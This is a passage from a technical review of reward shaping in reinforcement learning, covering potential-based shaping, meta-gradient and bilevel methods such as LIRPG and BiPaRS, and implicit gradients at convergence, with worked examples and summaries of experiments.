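So every extra term averages zero, and the shaped and unshaped updates are equal on average for any policy, even a very bad one. Gupta and colleagues first allow any constant c as the potential of terminal states, but that works only if all episodes have the same length, because otherwise the leftover term depends on when the agent finishes. They then avoid this problem by setting c to zero.

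A maze whose exit the agent has never found illustrates the result. Every unshaped return is zero. Each step towards the exit earns an immediate shaping reward, but the full shaped return from a cell is −Φ of that cell whatever the agent did next, provided the program sets the potential to zero when it ends the episode. REINFORCE uses only the full return, so the shaping gives it no information about which direction to go.

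A potential can change the variance of the updates. Programmers routinely reduce this variance by subtracting a baseline, a number that depends on the state and is usually an estimate of V^π, from the return. Φ has the same place in the formula, so it can lower or raise the variance, depending on how well it is chosen. For one-step episodes, Gupta and colleagues show that the variance rises if Φ(s) is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. They expect this when V* is the potential and the policy is mediocre, because V* is then far above the returns the agent gets.

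In the A–B–goal example, suppose the agent at B steps to the goal with probability ½. Let θ be the log-odds of that step, so that ψ is ½ for the step to the goal and −½ for the step back. At the agent's first decision at B, the step to the goal has a return of 1 and the step back has an average return of 0.68, so the average update from that decision is ½ × ½ × 1 − ½ × ½ × 0.68 = 0.08. Shaping subtracts Φ(B) from both returns, which leaves the average update at 0.08.

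| Φ(B) | Average update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 0.84, the current policy's value V^π(B) | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| 1, the optimal value V*(B) | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.339 |

### What remains for a meta-gradient

Suppose an outer level learns the potential by gradients. It lets the agent take one policy-gradient step on shaped reward, measures the true return J of the new policy, and adjusts the potential's parameters φ to raise J. Gupta and colleagues' Property 1 implies that this outer level gets almost no signal for adjusting φ. The argument below is derived from Property 1 and is not a theorem of theirs.

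Write the new policy's parameters as θ′ = θ + αĝ_φ, where α is the step size and ĝ_φ is the shaped update. For small α,

J(θ′) = J(θ) + α∇J(θ)·ĝ_φ + (α²/2) ĝ_φᵀHĝ_φ + terms of order α³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, its curvature. Let g be the average of ĝ_φ, which by Property 1 doesn't depend on φ. Averaging over the agent's experience gives

E[J(θ′)] = J(θ) + α∇J(θ)·g + (α²/2)[gᵀHg + tr(H Cov(ĝ_φ))] + terms of order α³

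The only place where φ appears, up to order α², is the covariance of the update, its variance in all directions. To first order in the step size, the expected meta-gradient for the potential is therefore zero. The derivation has these assumptions:

- The agent uses full returns from episodes that run to a terminal state, the potential is zero there, and the shaping reward has the same γ as the returns.
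- The experience comes from the current policy, so φ affects the rewards in it but not the states and actions.
- The update is a plain gradient step. Reward normalization, clipping and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale an update by its size, can all let the potential back in.
- The outer score comes from fresh episodes. If the program reuses the inner episodes, the errors of the two gradients are correlated and the average need not vanish.
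- J is smooth, and the updates are small enough for the terms of order α³ to be negligible.

If the agent makes several updates in a row, the same argument applies to each, and each contributes a term of order α². If the agent used the exact policy gradient instead of samples, the new policy would not depend on φ, and the meta-gradient would be exactly zero.

The problem is hard to notice because the meta-gradient computed from one batch of episodes isn't zero. In the example, raising Φ(B) by 0.1 lowers the update by 0.05 if the agent stepped to the goal and raises it by 0.05 if it went back. Each happens half the time, so a sampled meta-gradient is sizeable but has a random sign. The noise is of order α, while the signal is of order α².

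The signal favours a potential that acts as a good baseline. At θ = 0 in the example, the curvature of the true return from B is −0.091, so variance in the update lowers the expected return. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the expected return from B by about 0.0011, and variance reduces this gain by 0.00008 without shaping and by 0.000004 with Φ(B) = 1. An outer level that optimized the variance term exactly would choose Φ(B) = 0.84, the value of the current policy, rather than V*(B) = 1. An agent that already subtracts an accurate estimate of V^π gets the same variance reduction without a potential. Where J curves upwards, variance raises the expected return, so the outer level would choose a potential that makes the updates noisier.

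### Where a potential still matters

A potential has more influence once one of the assumptions fails, and the first case is large updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy divides the update of an action by its probability, so rare actions get very large updates. They tested it on a bandit, a task with a single decision, whose actions (called arms) had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared a baseline slightly above the one with minimum variance to another equally far below it. Both give the same variance, but all 15 plotted runs reached the best arm with the higher baseline, while some runs settled on the second best with the lower one. A low baseline makes almost every return look good, so the agent repeats whatever it happened to try. A high baseline instead pushes it to try other actions.

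The difference can be large. On a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 of 100 runs ended on the worse arm, more often with larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues also constructed a three-armed bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy, while a baseline with higher variance always leads to the best one. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) later proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the natural policy gradient converges to a globally optimal policy with V^π as the baseline, although the variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. They attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates. Since a potential acts as a baseline, a high potential keeps a policy-gradient agent exploring, much as optimistic starting values do for Q-learning.

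Bootstrapping is the second case. Most current agents do not wait for the full return. They train a critic, a network that estimates V, and judge each action by the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). On shaped reward the critic should learn V − Φ, and if it does so exactly, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that the potential drops out of the error as well:

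r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potential therefore affects learning through the critic's mistakes, which are largest early in training. A new critic with outputs near zero, trained on shaped reward, behaves like a critic that starts near Φ and is trained on the original reward. If Φ is close to the true values, the agent gets useful temporal-difference errors from the first step.

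The third is function approximation. Wiewiora proved the equivalence for tabular learning and left the analysis of continuous states to future work. Some of the equivalence carries over, since adding Φ(s) to a Q-network's output as a fixed offset gives the same errors, and so the same updates, as shaping. But Φ can be any function of the state, including one that the network could not represent or compute from its own inputs, and shaping then gives the agent information it would otherwise lack. The potential may also come from the agent itself. Bahrpeyma describes work by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), who used the agent's current value estimate as the potential and reported faster training across a suite of Atari games, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that learning got worse in some environments. Errors in such an estimate can compound, because the agent learns its values from rewards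 shaped by those values. Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network, but presents this as a design idea rather than an established remedy.

The last case is a truncated return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the estimator that most policy-gradient programs use today as shaping with Φ = V, followed by a steeper discount γλ, with λ between 0 and 1, that cuts off the noise from distant rewards. Under the steeper discount the cancellation is incomplete. Without a critic, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to

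−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + …]

For λ = 1, only −Φ(sₜ) is left. For smaller λ, the potentials of later states remain, and these depend on what the agent did. In the example with λ = 0, the agent judges a step from B only by its immediate shaped reward, and the average update is ¼[1 − 0.9Φ(A)]. An outer level now has a first-order signal and can use it to lower Φ(A), which pushes the agent towards the goal faster. But a potential above 1.11 at A reverses the average update and teaches the agent to go back. The truncation that gives the potential this first-order influence therefore also lets a bad potential mislead the agent permanently.

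### Potentials with the same optimum in 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how far potentials that share an optimum can differ in practice. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. One task has a wall in the way, and the other has a line of lava that ends the episode with no reward. Each barrier has a single opening, and the map changes every episode. The agent sees only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory. It learns for 3 million steps with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using a critic and λ = 0.95. The task gives a reward only at the goal, and the reward is larger for a quicker arrival. Episodes last at most 324 steps.

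Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared no shaping with two potentials: the negative straight-line distance to the goal and the negative length of the shortest path around the obstacles. A control condition rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for increasing that distance. They ran each condition with 10 random seeds and preregistered the main comparisons. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training.

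| Shaping reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress bonus without charge | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped with lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not help with lava, and with a wall and a 5 × 5 view it made learning significantly slower. The progress bonus ruined learning in all 20 runs. The agents went round in loops, which the bonus rewards but a potential does not.

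Both potentials also made agents end more episodes in lava early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. The potentials must be zero in terminal states and are negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava halfway to the goal earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns at most 0.12 under the straight-line potential. Over a whole episode, ending in lava and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, and lava is never optimal, but an agent that has hardly begun to learn responds to the immediate reward.

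With a wall and the 5 × 5 view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. A negative potential gives a small positive reward on every step, even for standing still, because γΦ is slightly above Φ. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out gave more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal (2.51–2.77 against 2.11–2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this caused the failures by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which makes the reward for standing still negative. Two of 10 agents still never learned, so the cause is still unknown. They suspect that the critic cannot learn V − Φ from such a narrow view, or that the program's reward normalization interferes.

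All the potentials preserve the ranking of policies, apart from a small effect of the time limit. The experiment covers only two small tasks and one PPO configuration, and the shortest-path potential contains information about the whole map that the agent never sees. Its benefit may come partly from this information, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this, for example by giving the distance directly to the critic.

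On the humanoid robot, the benefit was different. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained the robot to run with rewards for an upright body, a given height and symmetrical joints, added either directly or in potential-based form. Over ten runs each, the variance of the final score was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. Multiplying the weight of a reward by anything from 0.1 to 10 hardly changed the potential-based agents, while agents with large direct rewards neglected the running task. Stable training required replacing γ by 1 in the shaping reward, which gives up exact invariance and leaves a direct reward of 1% of the potential on each step. The insensitivity to weights helps an engineer who tunes them by hand, but it would give an optimizer tuning the same weights an almost flat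 objective.

### Why many designers dropped the form

Gupta and colleagues give four reasons for abandoning potentials: they depend only on the state, they are equivalent to initializing Q-learning differently, they leave the expected policy gradient unchanged, and they can increase its variance. The third objection does not apply to a free-form shaper, because the sum of its rewards can depend on the agent's action. It therefore changes the average update at first order, which gives the outer level a usable gradient. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARFI, tunes such a shaper, and Hu and colleagues do so through a learned weight z(s, a). The same freedom allows a free-form shaper to change the optimal policy.

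Their experimental case against potentials is weaker than their theoretical one. In cart-pole they gave the agent a bonus whenever it acted like a known good policy. Adding the bonus directly led to a return of 498.9, while a potential-based version reached only 8.98. With a bonus for imitating a bad policy, the results reversed, to 9.04 and 500. But their potential depended on the action as well as the state, and in that case the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a). The shaping therefore penalizes each recommended action by exactly the amount the heuristic meant to reward it, which is why good advice failed and bad advice succeeded. The results are not evidence about potentials that depend only on the state, but they confirm that advice about actions can't be put in potential-based form without a correction.

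Keeping the potential-based form is most appealing when the potential comes from an unreliable source. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use progress scores from a large language model as potentials and argue that wrong scores can slow learning but never change which policy is best. They test four potentials on three states in a row, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the last step. The same policy is best in each case, even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. However, their figures can be reproduced only if the terminal state keeps its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the terminal state. If that state had a potential of −10 and the others zero, reaching it would give a return of 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, and the agent would do better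 to stay put forever for a return of −1. The claim about arbitrarily wrong scores holds once the programmer sets the terminal potential to zero.

Learned potentials can speed up learning, as Zou and colleagues showed on cart-poles and mazes. They derived their potential from value estimates on other tasks and gave it to agents that learn bootstrapped Q-values, for which a good potential provides a good starting point. This result is consistent with the vanishing meta-gradient, because they didn't obtain the potential from a gradient through a policy update. The vanishing gradient becomes a problem when an outer level has to learn the potential by differentiating through the agent's own policy-gradient steps.

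## Gradients taken through the policy update

A free-form shaper, unlike a potential, can change the average policy update. An outer level can therefore compute how a different shaper would have changed the update and whether the agent would then have done better on the task.

### One policy update and the chain rule

Let F(s, a) be a shaping reward with adjustable parameters φ, for example the weights of a neural network. One round of training goes as follows:

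1. The agent collects episodes with its current policy, and the program updates the policy on the shaped reward: θ′ = θ + α Σₜ ψₜ G̃ₜ. As before, ψₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). G̃ₜ is the discounted sum of task reward and shaping reward from step t onwards.
2. The program estimates ∇J(θ′), the gradient of the true return at the new policy.
3. The program moves φ in the direction that would have given the new policy a higher true return.

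The true return depends on φ only through θ′, so the chain rule gives the meta-gradient

∇_φ J(θ′) = α Σₜ [ψₜ · ∇J(θ′)] × Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_φ F(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The bracket is a single number for each step t. It is positive if making the action aₜ more likely would raise the new policy's true return, and negative if that would lower the return. A positive number raises the shaping rewards from step t onwards, and a negative one lowers them.

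The formula needs only two gradients and a dot product for each step, with no second derivatives. It covers only one policy update, so it leaves out the shaping reward's later effects.

### Learning the whole reward

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived this gradient for a neural network that assigns a reward to every state and action. They built on earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who defined a reward as optimal for a given agent in a given environment if training on it leads that agent to the highest true return. Their method, LIRPG, works for agents that learn, whereas earlier algorithms searched exhaustively for such rewards or worked only for agents that plan ahead with a model.

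They did not aim for policy invariance. They argue that an agent with limited memory, computation or data will not reach the optimal policy anyway, so a reward that changes which policy is optimal may still improve its behaviour.

Estimating ∇J(θ′) should take new episodes from the new policy. To collect fewer episodes, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old ones and correct for the mismatch by importance sampling, which multiplies each term by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. With reused episodes, the formula implies that in a task with one decision and one sampled episode, the gradient for the chosen action's learned reward has the same sign as its return. An action with a positive return therefore gets a higher learned reward even if a better action was available. Larger batches reduce this effect, as does subtracting an estimate of the expected return, which actor-critic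 programs usually do.

LIRPG, added to the standard algorithm A2C, beat plain A2C on all 15 Atari games tested and by more than 10% on nine, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. It also beat a version of A2C that received a small constant bonus for every step survived, on all but two games. However, the plotted LIRPG results use the best values found for two extra settings in a separate search for each game, with six candidate values for one setting and four for the other, while plain A2C kept its default settings. Part of the gain may come from this selection.

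The second set of tests used simulated MuJoCo robots, with PPO as the base learner. Zheng and colleagues made the task reward sparser by delivering the accumulated reward every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, LIRPG improved on PPO in four of five tasks and did worse in the fifth, Ant. They then removed the task reward from the inner level, so that the policy trained on the learned reward alone. Performance was about the same in three tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. In these runs, the task reward affected the policy only through the outer objective.

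In *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020) compared the learned reward to a hyperparameter, a setting such as a learning rate that people tune against a validation score. They wrote out the full outer gradient and showed that LIRPG keeps only the effect of the rewards used in the latest update. It drops the reward parameters' effect on the earlier updates that produced θ, and any direct effect on a policy network that takes those parameters as an input.

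Stadie and colleagues' own method relies on the direct response. A small learned function turns the last-layer weights of the reward network into scaling factors and offsets for the last layer of the policy network. The outer gradient can then flow from the policy into the reward network without passing through any policy update. To teach the policy how to respond to different rewards, they add random noise to the reward parameters during training.

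On MuJoCo tasks with their ordinary, frequent rewards, this method reached a higher final performance than PPO and LIRPG (five runs per curve), although it was slower on some tasks in the first half of training. LIRPG did not improve PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. Stadie and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. In a test on Hopper, the direct term alone beat both the LIRPG term alone and all the terms together. They also tried the potential-based shaping of 1999 and found no measurable effect on final performance.

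An added penalty keeps the learned reward close to the task reward when both are summed over a short stretch of an episode. If the sums matched exactly over every whole episode, each policy would have the same undiscounted return under both rewards, so the best policy would not change. In practice, the match was loose. On Hopper and Walker2d, the learned return was generally above the task return for the first half of training and below it later.

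### A learned weight on a given reward

Hu and colleagues' BiPaRS (bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping) learns only the weight z(s, a), parameterized by φ, on a designer's shaping reward f. Because the weight multiplies f, BiPaRS cannot add shaping reward where f is zero.

Their theorem gives the outer gradient as

∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ log π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) ]

where Q^π comes from the task reward alone. This is the policy gradient from the first section with φ in place of θ. The formula is exact but not yet usable, because it contains the derivative of the policy with respect to the shaping parameters, and the policy network does not contain those parameters. Hu and colleagues propose three approximations.

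**Explicit mapping** makes the weights an additional input to the policy network, so that the network computes π(a | s, z(s)). The outer gradient is then

∇_φ J ≈ E[ ∇_z log π(a | s, z) · ∇_φ z(s) · Q^π(s, a) ]

This option needs the least computation, in proportion to m, the number of shaping parameters. It ignores how the weights affect what the policy learns and measures only how the current network's output would change if its input changed. But z(s) is a fixed function of the state at any given time, so the agent sees the same state with different weights only as z drifts during training. Stadie and colleagues add noise to provide this variation, but Hu and colleagues' algorithm has no comparable noise.

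**Meta-gradient learning** is the one-step calculation from the start of this section with F = z · f. For a batch of N sampled actions,

∇_φ θ′ ≈ α Σᵢ ψᵢ Σₜ γᵗ f(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) ∇_φ z(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)

where the inner sum runs along the episode that follows sample i. It treats the old parameters θ as a constant, which ignores the influence of the weights on all earlier updates. If n is the number of policy parameters, ∇_φ θ′ is a table of n × m numbers, and building it would cost N · n · m operations. Taking the dot product of each ψᵢ with the true-return gradient first turns every sample into a single number and reduces the cost to about N(n + m). Unlike LIRPG, the algorithm collects a new batch from the updated policy for the outer step.

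**Incremental meta-gradient learning** keeps a running estimate h of ∇_φ θ, which starts at zero and changes with every inner update:

h ← (I + α Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ ∇_θ ψᵢ) h + α Σᵢ ψᵢ ∇_φ Q̃ᵢ

Here Q̃ᵢ is the shaped return of sample i. The last term is the one-step gradient, and the first carries forward the influence of earlier updates. The recursion treats the sampled states and actions as given, and it treats all earlier weights as if they were the current ones. It also requires the second derivatives ∇_θ ψᵢ, an n × n matrix for each sample, and Hu and colleagues give the computational complexity as N · n³. Their discrete cart-pole policy has only about 130 parameters, but n³ is over two million. For the simulated humanoid, they used a much smaller policy network and dropped the second-derivative term, so h became the sum of all the one-step gradients so far.

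### A worked update

Suppose a task has one decision, with a task reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The designer's f misleads the agent by giving a bonus of 2 for B and 0 for A. The weight z on this bonus starts at 1, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing A, starting at 0, so the agent initially chooses A with probability p = 0.5. Both step sizes are 1, and the updates use exact averages over the two actions.

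The gradient of the shaped return is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z) = 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25. The inner update therefore gives θ′ = −0.25, which lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.438. The true return equals this probability, so it falls by the same amount.

For the outer update, raising the weight by one unit would have changed θ′ by −2p(1 − p) = −0.5. At the new policy, the true return rises with θ at a rate of 0.438 × 0.562 = 0.246. The meta-gradient is the product, 0.246 × (−0.5) = −0.123, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.877 and the bonus for B falls from 2 to 1.75. The bonus makes B look better as long as the weight is above 0.5.

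| Rounds completed | Weight z | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 10 | −0.12 | 0.50 |

After ten rounds the weight is negative, so the bonus for B has become a penalty, but the policy has only just returned to where it started. An agent without shaping would choose A 87% of the time by then.

The incremental method agrees with the one-step method in the first round because h starts at zero. In the second round it also accounts for the first update, which makes the meta-gradient −0.195 instead of −0.117. The weight drops below 0.5 after three rounds instead of five.

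Explicit mapping can even move the shaping weight z in the wrong direction. Let the log-odds of choosing A be θ + wz, with w starting at zero. If z starts at 1, the inner update moves the policy towards B and makes w negative, so the outer level correctly lowers z. But if z starts at 0.3, the shaped rewards are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the inner update moves the policy towards A. Because z is positive, this makes w positive too. The network now chooses A more often when z is higher, so the outer level raises z, which increases the misleading bonus.

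### Alignment rests on the outer level

The product z · f is not potential-based even when f is, because the potential terms no longer cancel when the weight varies from step to step. No theorem guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same, and in the worked example B is the best action under the shaped reward whenever z is above 0.5. The agent learns the original task only if the outer level corrects the weight in time.

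If the outer step size in the example is 0.1 instead of 1, the weight stalls near 0.89 and the agent ends up choosing B almost every time. The meta-gradient contains the factor p(1 − p) twice, once for the inner update and once for the true return, so it shrinks quickly as the agent settles on one action. At p = 0.01 it is about 600 times smaller than in the first round. Outer updates therefore barely correct the weight once the agent has settled on the wrong action.

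In their cart-pole experiments, Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights to 0.00001 when f was helpful. When f was harmful or random, they raised it fiftyfold, to 0.0005, so that the weights would move quickly away from their starting value of 1. A designer who does not know whether f is harmful cannot choose the rate this way, and Hu and colleagues do not report a single rate that works in both cases.

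Bahrpeyma classes LIRPG and BiPaRS as performance-driven methods without a proof of invariance, but adds that such methods can at least detect when a shaping reward is harmful, unlike potential-based methods that ignore performance.

### Cart-pole with good, bad and random advice

Hu and colleagues' experiments all use PPO as the inner learner. In their cart-pole task, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart leaves the track, or after 200 steps, so 200 is the best possible score. The agent picks one of two pushes in the discrete version and sets the force itself in the continuous version. Each method trained for 1.2 million steps with 20 random seeds.

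The BiPaRS experiments compared the method with PPO alone, with naive shaping, which adds the shaping reward f at full strength, and with dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). DPBA trains an additional value function to turn any reward into a potential over states and actions. Bahrpeyma notes that later work found DPBA's proof of policy invariance to be wrong.

The helpful f, described in the first section, gives 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans. The harmful f gives −0.1 when the pole's angle becomes smaller. The random f takes values between −1 and 1.

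| Shaping reward | Continuous version | Discrete version |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO alone) | about 180 | 170 |
| Helpful | slightly better than PPO alone | almost 200 with every shaping method |
| Harmful | explicit mapping 130; one-step and incremental close to 180 | one-step and incremental above PPO alone |
| Random | explicit mapping about 170, the best of the three | about 150 for all three |

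With helpful advice, naive shaping did about as well as BiPaRS in the discrete version, so this test shows only that learning the weights did not hurt performance. In the continuous version, the average weight did move in the right direction, rising from 1 to 1.5 with the one-step method and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

BiPaRS compares best with the other methods in the harmful test. Naive shaping and DPBA performed poorly throughout, while the BiPaRS weights became negative and turned the bad advice into good advice. The test is easier than it may seem, because advice that is always wrong is as informative as advice that is always right, and the outer level only has to learn that the sign is reversed.

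Random advice is harder, since neighbouring states may get opposite signals. All three versions beat the other shaping methods, but none reached the score that PPO got without shaping in the first experiment. Hu and colleagues conclude that BiPaRS can ignore shaping rewards that do not help, though ignoring them completely would have been better in this test.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues froze the weight functions learned with the harmful f and used them to train new policies. The new agents learned much faster than those in the first run and ended up with better policies than PPO alone produced. Much of the difficulty in the first run therefore came from learning the weights and the policy at the same time. The comparison does not count the experience used to learn the weights. It also does not show whether the weights would help on a different task, because the new agents faced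 the same one.

Hu and colleagues noticed that the learned weights hardly differed between states when f was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. They replaced the weight function with a single learned number, and in the continuous version the agent learned better and faster this way than with any other method, for both the helpful and the harmful f. One number was enough to express whether the advice was right, so the neural network's extra parameters brought no benefit.

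They then built a case in which a single weight could not be enough. The agent got 0.1 for reducing the pole's angle when it leaned to the right and −0.1 for the same correction when it leaned to the left. The three BiPaRS methods performed best, and the single weight did worse than before. The weights learned by explicit mapping, plotted over 100 states, change considerably with the pole's angle, as they should, but also with the cart's position. The dependence on position is harder to explain, because the shaping reward is wrong on one side of vertical wherever the cart is. It may reflect the need to keep the cart on the track, or it may be noise.

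A designer rarely knows beforehand whether advice is wrong everywhere or only in some states. The experiments suggest starting with a single weight and adding state-dependent weights only if that fails.

### Five simulated robots

The MuJoCo tests ask what happens when a plausible shaping reward conflicts with the task. Hu and colleagues took f from work on safety constraints, where it limits the force in a robot's joints:

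f(s, a) = w(0.25 − average size of the joint torques)

The constant w, between 10 and 100 depending on the task, brings f to the same scale as the task reward. An agent that follows f keeps its torques small, which probably limits its speed. Hu and colleagues ignored the safety purpose and evaluated the agents only on the task reward. They limited the weights to between −1 and 1.

The BiPaRS experiments used Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with ten runs each. Training lasted 4.8 million steps on Walker2d and 3.2 million on the others. The baselines were naive shaping, DPBA and RCPO, the constrained learning algorithm from which BiPaRS takes f. On Hopper, the one-step and incremental methods did far better than all the others, followed by explicit mapping.

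BiPaRS agents increased their torques on Hopper and Walker2d, even though f favors smaller ones. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah their torques still fell, but more slowly. With the one-step and incremental methods on Hopper, the average torque first fell and then rose again. The agent in the worked example likewise follows the harmful shaping at first, because the weights start at 1, and recovers only after the outer level has reduced them.

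Hu and colleagues do not discuss PPO without shaping in these tests. They concede that f makes the tasks harder and that their scores may not match the best available. The experiment shows that learned weights limit the damage from a bad shaping reward, but not that they speed up learning. The comparison between versions on Humanoid is also uneven, because the incremental method had the smaller policy network.

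### Outer levels without this gradient

Some later work extends the meta-gradient's horizon. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned reward functions across many lifetimes. Their outer objective is the return over an agent's whole lifetime, so the learned reward can encourage exploration that raises returns much later.

Two more recent methods have the same two levels but do not differentiate through the policy update. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that must perform well in environments whose dynamics differ from those in training. The developer can test an agent in a set of validation environments but gets back only a score, not the states and actions. For example, a client may let a security company test an agent on a copy of its network while keeping the network's details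 private. Step 2 of the one-step method is then impossible, because estimating ∇J(θ′) requires the states and actions from each episode.

The method therefore uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that randomly samples sets of shaping parameters and shifts later samples towards those that score well. A separate PPO agent trains on each set, and all the agents start from the same inherited policy. The agent with the best validation score becomes the starting point for the next round. This measures the effect of many policy updates at once, but it requires a training run for every candidate. The shaped reward replaces the task reward in the training environments, so the task influences the agent only through the validation score and a first phase of training on the original reward.

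On MuJoCo tasks, the resulting agents outperformed plain PPO in unseen test environments and did about as well as agents trained on both the training and validation environments with full access to the episodes. According to the same work, earlier two-level methods aim either to match expert supervision or to maximize performance within the training distribution. BiPaRS does the latter, since its outer score comes from the task on which the agent trains.

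The other recent method applies the two-level problem to language models. In training from human feedback, a reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, which is a sparse reward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) spreads this score over the tokens, the word fragments that the language model produces one by one. Explanation methods estimate how much each token contributed to the score. The outer level sets the weights on these estimates by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results of the weights tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones.

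The paper also claims that spreading the score by any additive explanation method is a form of potential-based shaping and preserves the optimal policies. This is plausible if each response's shares always add up to its original score and later tokens are not discounted, since every response then keeps its total reward. Such a method would have both an outer level that selects by performance and a guarantee that the optimal policies are preserved, and none of the additive shaping methods in Bahrpeyma's sample has both. It would do this by moving existing reward to earlier steps, whereas BiPaRS adds new reward.

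Researchers have also continued trying to avoid the second derivatives that make the incremental method computationally demanding. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* lists reward shaping among the applications of an algorithm designed to do this. In its formulation, the outer level evaluates the optimal policy for the shaped reward rather than the policy after one more update.

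## Gradients taken at the learner's fixed point

A one-step meta-gradient measures only how the shaping reward affects the next policy update. Differentiating through a whole training run would measure the full effect, but would require storing every update. Gupta and colleagues avoid this storage by assuming that the inner learner has converged. A converged policy satisfies an equation that determines how the policy would change if the reward changed, regardless of the path the learner took.

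### Differentiating the convergence condition

Let U(θ, φ) be the average inner update for policy parameters θ and reward parameters φ. At the converged policy θ* the update is zero:

U(θ*, φ) = 0

If φ changes slightly, θ* has to move so that the update stays at zero. Differentiating the condition gives

H · dθ*/dφ + A = 0, and so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A

where H = ∂U/∂θ and A = ∂U/∂φ. The chain rule then gives the implicit gradient of the true return J:

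∇_φ J(θ*) = −∇J(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ A

A measures how strongly a change in the reward pushes the policy, and H measures how quickly an opposing push builds up as the policy moves. If the learner maximizes a smooth objective, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of that objective.

In the one-decision task from the last section, action A earns a task reward of 1 and action B earns a misleading bonus of 2z. Suppose the agent also earns the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The average update is then p(1 − p)(1 − 2z − θ), where θ is the log-odds of action A and p is its probability. The update is zero at θ* = 1 − 2z, so at z = 1, θ* = −1 and p = 0.27. At that point the derivatives of the update with respect to θ and z are H = −0.197 and A = −0.393, so dθ*/dz = −A/H = −2, which matches the formula for θ*. Multiplying by the slope of the true return with respect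 to θ, 0.197, gives an implicit gradient of −0.393, so the outer level lowers the bonus.

If the entropy weight were 0.1 instead of 1, the agent would settle at θ* = −10 and the implicit gradient would shrink to about −0.0009. Gupta and colleagues note that, more generally, a small change in the reward often leaves the final policy unchanged, so the outer gradient is zero or nearly zero. They therefore add a penalty on large policy weights or a bonus for entropy to the inner objective, which makes the final policy vary smoothly with the reward.

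This method does not help learn a potential, because the potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. A is therefore zero on data from the current policy, and so is the implicit gradient.

### Avoiding the inverse

For a policy with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. Three steps avoid building it:

1. Compute the vector x = ∇J(θ*)ᵀ(−H)⁻¹ first, so that only vectors are ever stored.
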